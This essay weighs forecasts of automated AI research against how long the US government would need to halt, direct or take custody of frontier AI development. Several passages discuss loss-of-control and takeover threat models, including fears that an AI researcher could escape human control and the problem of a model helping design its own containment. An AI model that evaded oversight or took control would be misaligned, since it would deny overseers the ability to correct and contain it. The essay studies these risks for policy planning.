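The most quoted measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, publishes the measure and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

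A ten-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon cannot necessarily do everything an employee does in ten hours, because METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. The people METR times are also new to each task, like freelancers on their first day.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found a horizon of around 110 minutes for then-leading models such as OpenAI's o3. At the time, METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

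Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reported this pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once labs were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It had not slowed by November, but the prediction also covers 2027.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redoes the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size hardly matters for setting a deadline, because at the current pace horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little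 over four months.

More importantly, the same multiple can represent a large or a small advance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two minutes to half an hour are about equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed the easier range long ago, so their recent gains are probably more impressive than their earlier ones.

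The biggest gap in the evidence concerns judgement. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. A lab cannot automate its research unless models can choose which experiment to run next, which is closer to this open-ended work than to fixing a bug.

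### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

For METR's other November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

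On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

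Some speed-up appears in every version of METR's analysis, so the evidence that progress has accelerated is fairly solid. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. However, outsiders have to trust METR's estimate of AI's share, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

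If the estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of the lab's methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much research labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

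Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra thinks the observed figures were already enough.

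### The case for 2027

METR's study changed the AI Futures Project's forecast more than any other evidence. In August the project's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect one in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

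They calculate that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways of predicting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
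| Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All four methods depend heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic, so the agreement between their dates is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates would move together. The February date also gets later when Lifland and colleagues add an estimate of how small the speed-up was in May.

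In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo 2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their own *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, a separate forecasting group, had also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

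### The case for a longer wait

The best evidence for a slower path is how AI performs on real work inside the labs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

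Extrapolating from METR's chart, Naam puts the best models' 80% horizon in September at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The extrapolation probably explains some of the gap, since METR's November measurement reached 27 hours only at a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is always shorter. Critics also suggested to Naam that some of the internal tasks might be impossible, or that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, but even a gap a tenth as large would matter.

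OpenAI's own reports fit this mixed picture. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents were finishing only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failing 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running models. Agents that need this much supervision can still save researchers a lot of time, but they are far from able to run a laboratory.

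The disagreement over dates is partly about where the trend starts. Kokotajlo's best guess in April was that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. The table shows when models would reach that horizon from each of Naam's two figures, at METR's current pace and at its original one.

| 80% horizon in September 2026 | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
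|---|---|---|
| 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's chart | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 12 minutes, from OpenAI's internal work | Late 2030 | Mid-2034 |

The bottom row may overestimate the time needed. Kokotajlo chose his requirement with METR's tidy tasks in mind, and a model that could reliably do a month of messy office work might be enough. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict, so even seven months could be too short. The AI Futures Project also had doubts about this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

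In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. A study that AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) picked up from Ars Technica in October illustrates how organisations can set the pace. Coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it all.

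This is a good argument about the economy, but it is less reassuring to a security agency, because a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whether or not most companies have worked out how to use it. The argument applies better to the labs, since they are also organisations with approvals, limited chips and managers who have to decide what to try next.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks nobody has enough evidence to predict precisely when powerful AI will arrive, so people should spread their probabilities over many years and make plans that would work whether it comes soon or much later. The AI Futures Project's record gives his view some support. Its forecasters have moved their dates by a year or more within months, so their error bars should probably be wide.

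### What would prove each side wrong?

If nobody deliberately slows down and the leading labs still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues' forecast of the most likely outcome will have been wrong. They relied mainly on METR's estimate, so if METR repeated its study in the spring and found Anthropic back near its old pace, they would already have little reason to keep such an early date.

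Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has. His case would be much weaker if Anthropic's models reliably completed day-long tasks in everyday research, or if OpenAI's figure rose from 12 minutes to several hours by next summer. Rapid progress on open-ended work would count against Kapoor and his co-authors, for example if METR's staff started using tests that AI had designed. It would also cast doubt on their view of organisations if a lab handed most of its research decisions to AI and its progress jumped within months.

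Ord's position is much harder to refute, because almost anything that happens in a single year is consistent with a forecast spread over decades. Although this makes the forecast sensible to believe, it also makes it a poor basis for setting a deadline.

### Why a government may see the deadline late

Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published data on model training that included an unreleased model. According to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), he warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of its successors as early as 2027, and that people's ability to understand and monitor the models might not keep up.

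Most public measurements don't cover these systems. METR's time-horizon chart includes only public models, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable ones, because METR skips some releases and can take a while to publish results. A government that relied on the chart would be tracking older models.

Anthropic's reporting shows how long the delay can be. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November, METR judged that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already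 have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public therefore learned of this almost four months later, roughly the period in which time horizons double.

The labs themselves may not be sure. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because a staff survey on how people used the models was too small and its questions were too crude.

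Officials can see more than the public because CAISI tests some models before release. But automated AI research would probably begin with a model that a lab kept for its own researchers, and the lab would not have to tell the government about it. Officials who wait for a dangerous product to appear, as they did with Fable 5, could miss the deadline.

### Early, middle and late dates

Each date below is for the third deadline, automated AI research, though the sources define it slightly differently.

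| | Date | Source | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | July to September 2027 | Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation of research taste | AI that a lab would prefer to the best human researchers |
| Middle | March 2028 | OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision |
| Late | Mid-2034 | A calculation from Naam's figures, not his own forecast | AI that could replace a lab's programmers |

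OpenAI's target of March 2028 seems the best date to plan around. OpenAI has commercial reasons to sound optimistic, but by its own measurements it met its September 2026 target for a research intern on time, and Sentinel forecasts superhuman AI in about 2028, which is at least as aggressive. The early date depends on METR's estimate being roughly right and progress staying fast for another eight to ten months. The late date depends on the labs' everyday work being a better guide than benchmarks and the doubling time returning to its 2025 level. The systems could arrive even later than that, because people would still have to make the research decisions after a lab's programming was automated.

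## Is there enough time?

If automated AI research arrives in March 2028, the US government has about 15 months to act. It could stop a model's release within days. Putting the labs under compulsory security and directing some of their work would probably take five months too long. Holding the models in government custody at SL5, the security level meant to keep out the most capable states, would take about two and a half years too long. The government would have time for that only if AI progressed much more slowly than the leading labs expect, or if somebody slowed it down.

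### A simple sum

The time a government needs is roughly:

recognising the danger + deciding to act + gaining legal authority + the longest of three jobs (secure facilities, cleared staff, a working organisation) − whatever is already done

Different people can do the three jobs at the same time, so the longest job sets the minimum total time. Investigators can vet researchers while builders put up walls and lawyers write contracts. For custody at SL5, the facilities might take 42 months, the staff 11 and the organisation 12, which makes the minimum 42 months rather than the 65 they would take in sequence. The work can't overlap completely because staff can't practise working in a building until it exists.

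Work already done saves time only if it shortens the longest task. OpenAI and Anthropic are close to SL3, for example, but that saves no time if a project at SL3 has to wait for security clearances anyway.

Nobody seems to have published a calculation like this, so the totals in the table are new. They are rough estimates, because the figure for each term is a judgement based on what is known about the laws, the security work, the staffing and past takeovers. The totals are in months from early December 2026. "Directed development" means that the labs stay private, the government makes SL3 compulsory, a core team has clearances, and officials choose some of the work.

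| Term | Fast | Ordinary | Slow | Basis for the ordinary figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the danger | 0 | 4 | 12 | The delay before outsiders learned how capable Anthropic's July models were |
| Decide | 1 | 2 | 24 | Mythos Preview to Executive Order 14409 |
| Gain legal authority | 1 | 3 | 24 | Slightly longer than the airport security law of 2001 |
| Longest job, directed development | 6 | 11 | 18 | A full core team with Top Secret clearances |
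| Longest job, custody at SL5 | 30 | 42 | 60 | New chips, plus six months to switch over |
| Already done, custody only | −6 | −6 | 0 | A draft standard and partly protected chips |
| Total, directed development | 8 | 20 | 78 | |
| Total, custody at SL5 | 26 | 45 | 120 | |

In the fast column, officials are already convinced, the labs co-operate, the government accepts interim clearances, and a two-year effort to improve security succeeds. In the slow column, the president takes as long as Roosevelt took to commit to the atomic bomb, Congress needs six months to pass a law that takes effect 18 months later, and reaching SL5 takes the full five years that one former Anthropic security specialist suggested. It is unlikely that everything would go that well or that badly at once.

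The table omits stopping a release because that takes only days. The government needed about one day for the Fable 5 order and a week for the Pentagon's label on Anthropic. Even a month in court would make little difference. But the Fable 5 order covered only foreigners, so a lab that could check its users' nationality might obey the next such order and keep serving Americans.

### The three dates

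The next table compares the ordinary totals with the early, middle and late dates for automated AI research. It uses August 2027 for the early forecast of July to September.

| Target | Ready at the ordinary pace | Fast to slow | Early: August 2027 | Middle: March 2028 | Late: mid-2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | Within a week | A day to a month | In time | In time | In time |
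| Directed development | August 2028 | August 2027 to June 2033 | A year late | 5 months late | Almost 6 years to spare |
| Custody at SL5 | September 2030 | February 2029 to December 2036 | 3 years late | 2½ years late | Almost 4 years to spare |

Even in the fast version, custody would be in place 11 months after the middle date, while directed development would be ready just about by the early date.

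State control that misses a date by a few months may not be too late, because automated research would take time to have its full effect. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in a single year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if real progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At the 75% they later settled on, it would run roughly from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Directed development that started in August 2028 would therefore begin late in the process, possibly with time to influence the end of it. Custody that started in September 2030 would come after the process was over.

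### Which figure changes the answer most?

The arrival date matters most. If it moves from March 2028 to mid-2034, custody goes from being two and a half years late to almost four years early, and no plausible change to any other single figure has the same effect.

Slight over-optimism in AI companies' forecasts could also make a large difference to the time available. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Things they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. If OpenAI's target of March 2028 slipped in the same proportion, an automated researcher could arrive as late as September 2030, just as custody became possible at the ordinary pace. This estimate is weak because it applies a pattern from six-month predictions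 to a target 15 months away. A government should not count on the delay either, since Todd found that nearly everyone else had expected AI to progress too slowly.

Other forecasts from November 2026 also fall between the middle and late dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. On his view, directed development has a reasonable chance of being in time, but custody has a poor chance.

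Security work matters more for custody than anything else a government can influence. Even if officials recognised the danger, decided to act and got their legal authority today, the chips would delay them until December 2029.

For directed development, the clearances matter more. If the government accepted interim clearances, a full core team could be working in about four months. The longest task would then be bringing the labs properly up to SL3, which would take about six months. The total would fall from 20 months to 15, so directed development could start in March 2028. But if the government insisted on SL4, the labs would need at least another 18 months at their recent pace, and directed development would start in March 2029 at the earliest.

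### How long before officials believe it and act?

Recognition and decision are the hardest terms to estimate because they depend on what a few people believe.

The labs will see automated research coming before anyone else, and the public took almost four months to learn about the models Anthropic had in July. People take even longer to believe such evidence. Mowshowitz complains that many people who follow AI closely changed their forecasts only when METR confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their own progress. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI more than the experts did. Cabinet members have less time to think about AI than either group, so they may take more than four months to recognise that automated research is coming.

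Officials also have to plan around a forecast date that keeps changing. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shifted by more than a year after only three months of new evidence, and the same group moved its dates sharply again in November. Officials who wait for forecasts to settle before starting a three-year project will probably never start it.

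The two-month figure for the decision comes from a single case, the June executive order, and other decisions have been much faster or slower. British ministers took 12 days to decide on British Steel, and Roosevelt took two years to decide on the atomic bomb. If a disaster made the danger obvious tomorrow, recognition and decision might take days, and directed development could be ready in February 2028. If officials instead studied the question for two years, it would not be ready until June 2030. No other input changes this date as much.

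A president can also change direction without a disaster to prompt it. On 5 June 2026 Trump said it would be "a beautiful thing" for the government to own part of the AI companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. His remarks surprised some of the companies, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. Six months later the government still owned no shares in a frontier lab. A sudden statement from the president is therefore weak evidence that the government has decided anything.

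### Why a government might hold back, and why it might not need to

In March 2025, two writers made very different arguments about how quickly the US government would take control.

Leicht argued that commercial and political barriers would make securitisation later and slower than many people assumed. On the commercial side, he thought the state had little to add. The most promising route to advanced AI also produced things people would buy, so private investors were already paying for the research, and competition between American labs kept them from getting lazy. Unlike the atomic bomb, which would not have been built without the government, AI was progressing well on private money. He also thought ordinary progress in AI had much less military than economic value, because a military operation needs far more reliability than an office assistant does.

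Leicht argued on political grounds that a takeover would be expensive and require heavy-handed intervention in business, and that the Trump coalition wanted neither. The part of the coalition that cared most about AI wanted the government to leave technology companies alone. Even the president's plan for a strategic cryptocurrency reserve, which would have benefited some of his own supporters, met opposition and was weakened. The United States also seemed to be winning the AI race, which gave the government little reason to disrupt it. Leicht did not think these barriers ruled out a takeover, and he accepted that an external shock could outweigh them.

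In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Seth Herd (2025) argues that state control could come quickly. He agrees that nationalising the labs would be too clumsy if AGI is close, but thinks officials could get most of what they want without it. He imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading lab and politely asking to follow its progress, while mentioning that nobody wants a public fight involving Congress or the president. The lab lets them in, partly because existing laws on exporting military technology are so broad that refusing would be foolish. As AGI gets closer, the officials ask for more, and the government rushes through new laws if necessary.

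Herd expects national-security analysts to see the danger before politicians do and the evidence to become steadily harder to ignore, but he leaves open whether officials would act in time. He admits that his precedents are mixed. The US government greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, somewhat slowed the spread of missile technology, and failed to control cryptography. Herd is not a lawyer, and his survey of the relevant laws came largely from two chatbots.

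The events of 2026 fit Herd's account of the easy steps well. Without any order, Anthropic let officials vet the users of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at officials' request. When the government did need a law, it used export controls. The NSA was reportedly asking for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, which fits Herd's view that security officials would move first. But he was too dismissive of the courts. Anthropic fought the Pentagon's measures and got some of them blocked within weeks.

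Leicht's barriers held up less well, but some remain. His point about military value was the first to fail, once Mythos Preview could find and combine flaws in other people's software. The political barrier also weakened, because an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone took a leading product off the market in one evening. Opponents of state control are still active. In June, the R Street Institute published an essay by Adam Thierer arguing that every technological revolution brings the same calls for central control, and that Washington should reject them this time too.

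The commercial barrier has held. None of the government's steps in 2026 required it to replace the labs' investors or run their research. It has taken only the kinds of control that cost it almost nothing. Leicht had largely abandoned his doubts by the summer, but his original argument still explains this pattern well.

Herd's shortcut therefore reduces the first three terms of the sum, perhaps to almost nothing, but leaves the last one unchanged. Two polite officials can learn what a lab is doing and persuade it to delay a launch, but they can't redesign its chips.

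### How have earlier predictions of a takeover done?

Forecasters who expected the state to step in have been roughly right about the technology and too early, so far, about the lockdown.

In December 2024 Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops and war games about the near future of AI, described how the next three years might go if AGI arrived by the end of 2027. In his scenario, AI agents can do coding tasks lasting several days by the end of 2026. The government realises that AI will decide national power and, late that year, locks down the labs with oversight so strict it almost amounts to nationalisation.

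The prediction about coding was good. In METR's newest measurements, models can complete tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days, though they succeed only half the time. The predicted government action had not happened by early December 2026. Washington had a veto it could use and a list of voluntary commitments, but the labs still ran their own research and guarded their own models. A lockdown in the last weeks of the year would be very surprising.

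Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 that the government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It is too early to say he was wrong. If the project only has to be a set of contracts with private labs, it could be running by August 2028 on ordinary timelines. If it has to merge the leading labs, as he expected, the merger would take one to two years from a firm decision, so the president would have to decide by the end of 2027. There is no public sign of such a decision yet.

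In the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) have the government join the leading lab's management in October 2027 through a joint oversight committee. They described 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, with their median dates somewhat later, so this forecast cannot be scored yet either. In one respect the real government has moved faster than the scenario might suggest, since it withdrew a frontier model from the market 16 months before October 2027. Lifland and colleagues also estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later.

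Cheng and Katzke's forecast that government involvement would grow gradually over two to five years is the least dramatic and may be the best so far. It is also the easiest to fulfil, because almost any new rule counts as gradual growth.

These predictions are also hard to judge because they may affect what happens. Leicht thought many people had reasons to talk as if state control were inevitable. Established labs could use secret government work to shut out new competitors, defence companies could win contracts, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who disliked regulation but cared about national security. Others then prepared for securitisation because everyone said it was coming. If he was right, a forecast that comes true does so partly because it worked as lobbying, and the decision could come sooner than the history of steelworks and railways suggests.

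### Could AI do the security work faster?

The most hopeful objection to the sum is that it is based on how long such work took in the past. AI that speeds up research could also check code, look for weaknesses in a network, design parts of a chip and process background checks. Some of this is already practical, and it could save a lot of effort.

It would save less time, because most of that work is not the longest job. If AI eliminated the time needed for software checks and vetting, custody would still take 45 months. If it cut a year from the time needed for the chips, custody would come in September 2029, still 18 months after the middle date, and only if the buildings were ready too. A chip factory also needs months to make a new design after the engineers finish it, and using AI to design the buildings would not make the concrete set faster.

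The timing is also awkward, because AI would help most once it could do the work of a top research team, and the government wanted the security finished by then. Officials would be asking a model to help design the system meant to contain it. They would need a way to check its work, and attackers would also have capable models by that point.

The objection is strongest if AI helps engineers perfect the SL5 Task Force's workaround for existing chips, because the buildings would then take the longest to finish. If a government started a feasibility study now, the first small pilot site might be ready in about 18 months, or June 2028. That would still be three months late, but a little luck could make up the difference.

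### Could someone slow development down?

A government that cannot prepare faster could try to delay the deadline by slowing AI development. At the ordinary pace of preparation, custody becomes possible in September 2030. To move the middle date back that far, 15 months of expected progress would have to take 45, so AI development would have to run at a third of its expected speed from now on. For the early date, it would have to run at less than a fifth of its expected speed. Directed development would need a much smaller slowdown, and would be ready by the middle date if progress ran at three-quarters of its expected speed.

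Some prominent researchers want a slowdown for other reasons. Lifland and colleagues call it incredibly urgent to pause frontier development or "pace" it (limit its speed), because they think the labs are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher with human wishes. Ideally, they want the whole industry to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement. Their August forecast mentions a plan their group had already published for pacing the frontier in the United States. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, sees a risk of AI taking over within six to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

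A slowdown's big practical advantage over custody is that nobody has to build anything first. But somebody still has to recognise the danger and decide to act, and the time those two steps take is the hardest to predict.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the federal government is unlikely to be the one to slow AI development. His median date for superintelligence is now around early 2028. If the leading company has not solved alignment by then, he argues, avoiding a catastrophe may require a pause or very aggressive pacing within the next six to 12 months. The two main routes he sees are persuading the labs to slow down without government involvement and persuading California to pass a law or issue an executive order. He would turn to Congress and the White House only if a major incident in the next six months changed the politics.

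This differs sharply from his 2024 scenario, in which it was Washington that locked down the labs. It also suggests that the people most worried about short timelines do not expect the national-security state to act in time.

Both of Jurkovic's routes would be difficult. Each lab would like its competitors to slow down first, and a lab that stopped alone could lose its customers and perhaps its researchers. An agreement would be easier to keep if outsiders could check that labs were complying, and Jurkovic wants independent groups to start working on ways to measure AI progress and see how labs use their computing power. Nobody has shown that such checks would catch a lab determined to cheat.

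California has real power over the labs based there, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January 2027. Law360's *Becerra Wins Calif. Governor's Race With Legal Fights Ahead* lists AI policy among the main issues lawyers will watch during his term, along with new legal battles against the Trump administration. Jurkovic's window would leave Becerra between four and ten months to act. He could sign an order in that time, but the legislature would have to move unusually fast to pass a law, and a court might suspend either one. A pause ordered by California would give Washington more time, but it would not be securitisation, since the state has no intelligence service or army to hand the decisions to.

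The US government might not use that time well. Officials tend to act when a problem looks urgent, and a successful pause would make AI look less urgent, so they could take longer to recognise the problem and decide what to do. A pause would also shorten the American lead if Chinese labs carried on, and it would not protect existing models. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American lab trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the weights too. A pause would therefore help much more if the government used it to prepare secure chips and buildings than if it only waited.

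### Could a government manage with less?

The sum is based on custody at SL5, which is a demanding standard. A government may need less, depending on which threats it fears.

If a government mainly fears that criminals will use a public model, its existing veto may be enough. If it fears theft, the models need better protection, but officials do not need to choose the research or decide who runs the company. Taking custody of the models would add little protection until secure facilities existed.

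The hardest case for partial control is a lab that automates its research privately. The lab need not release anything, so a veto over releases would never apply. An official who learned about the project informally, as Herd imagines, could ask the lab to stop but might have no clear power to force it to.

A legal power to halt training would fill much of that gap, and it could be ready long before custody. The government would need to recognise the danger, decide and pass a law, but it would not have to build a data centre or get security clearance for a research team. On the ordinary figures, that takes nine months, so the power would be ready in September 2027, six months before the middle date and at the end of the early window. The law could start from the emergency halting orders in the outline of the SAFE AI Act.

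The government would also need inspectors who could tell whether a lab had obeyed. Inspecting a lab is a smaller job than running one, and CAISI's testers have some of the skills. But a training run can be spread over several sites, and a lab might disguise it as ordinary work for customers. The nine months therefore covers only getting the power to give the order, and it could take longer to be confident that the order had worked.

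A useful test from Mowshowitz is that a plan of this kind should not need more time than 2027 allows, and should still work if the crucial events come later. A plan that relies on custody at SL5 would take longer than 2027 allows. A plan that relies only on halting orders may not work if the events come later, because a government cannot keep the most valuable technology in the world switched off for years while other countries develop it. A halting power would have to be used to gain time for the slower security work, and that work would have to be under way before anyone needed to use the power.

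## What does haste cost, and what can be prepared in advance?

Moving fast would make some of the known problems with state control worse, especially secrecy, carelessness about safety and unchecked power. Preparing in advance could avoid some of that harm. If the US government cleared a core team now and Congress passed a standby law by June, directed development could be ready in about 12 months instead of 20. Custody at SL5 would not be ready by March 2028, however much the government prepared.

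### Two cases for state control

People who want the state to step in disagree about what it should do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security". They fear that a rival state could gain overwhelming military power, that terrorists could use AI to make a virus, and that people could lose control of AI that does its own research. They imagine a lab running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the lab would get through a decade of AI development in a year. They think people would probably lose control of the AI and would not get a second try.

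Despite this alarm, they reject a Manhattan Project for AI because China could see the site by satellite and would not wait for the United States to finish. They expect the great powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They want Washington to track every advanced chip, test the companies' safeguards by law and share intelligence about attackers, but they would leave the labs in private hands. They also advise against trying to keep out the best state hackers, because that could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. On their view, custody at SL5 would be a mistake even if there were time for it.

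The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants almost the opposite. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the public should take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He calls control of AI a question of sovereignty, and says a few untrustworthy owners hold a weapon of mass destruction while the public cannot see into their labs. He objects to a bill drafted by Anthropic. As he describes it, regulators would block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies, but that act no longer allows seizures and the Constitution requires compensation, so his plan would probably need a constitutional amendment.

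Hendrycks and his co-authors could get everything they want without any change in who owns the labs. Ackerman dislikes the labs' growing ties to the security agencies, so handing the models to the NSA would not satisfy him. The security argument is also more urgent than the ownership argument, because nobody can take a copied model back from a terrorist, whereas a legislature can change who owns a company at any time, although the owners may be richer and harder to defeat later.

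### Costs that grow with speed

Leicht gave five reasons in 2025 to be wary of securitisation. Haste makes at least three of them worse.

One problem with securitising AI development is that it closes the debate. Officials can tell outside experts that those experts don't know what the secret models can do, and can keep decisions about acceptable risk away from voters. Private labs are secretive too, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence show, but a legislature can order a company to publish safety information, while officials can cite national security to withhold their own. Haste makes the secrecy worse because somebody has to work out what is safe to publish, and that work is easy to put off. The agencies' quickly written framework for reviewing frontier models was still secret in mid-October.

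Leicht also thinks securitisation is irreversible, because secrets stay secret, contractors entrench themselves and the Pentagon resists giving up its budget. Past government interventions have a more mixed record. The US government returned the railways after 26 months and lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, but the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were meant to be temporary, have lasted more than 15 years.

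Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points out that nobody could recall a model capable of catastrophic cyberattacks once its weights were public. This is a good argument for being able to stop a release quickly, but a much weaker one for taking over a lab. A government in a hurry is also more likely to forget to set an end date for its controls, though one is easy to add.

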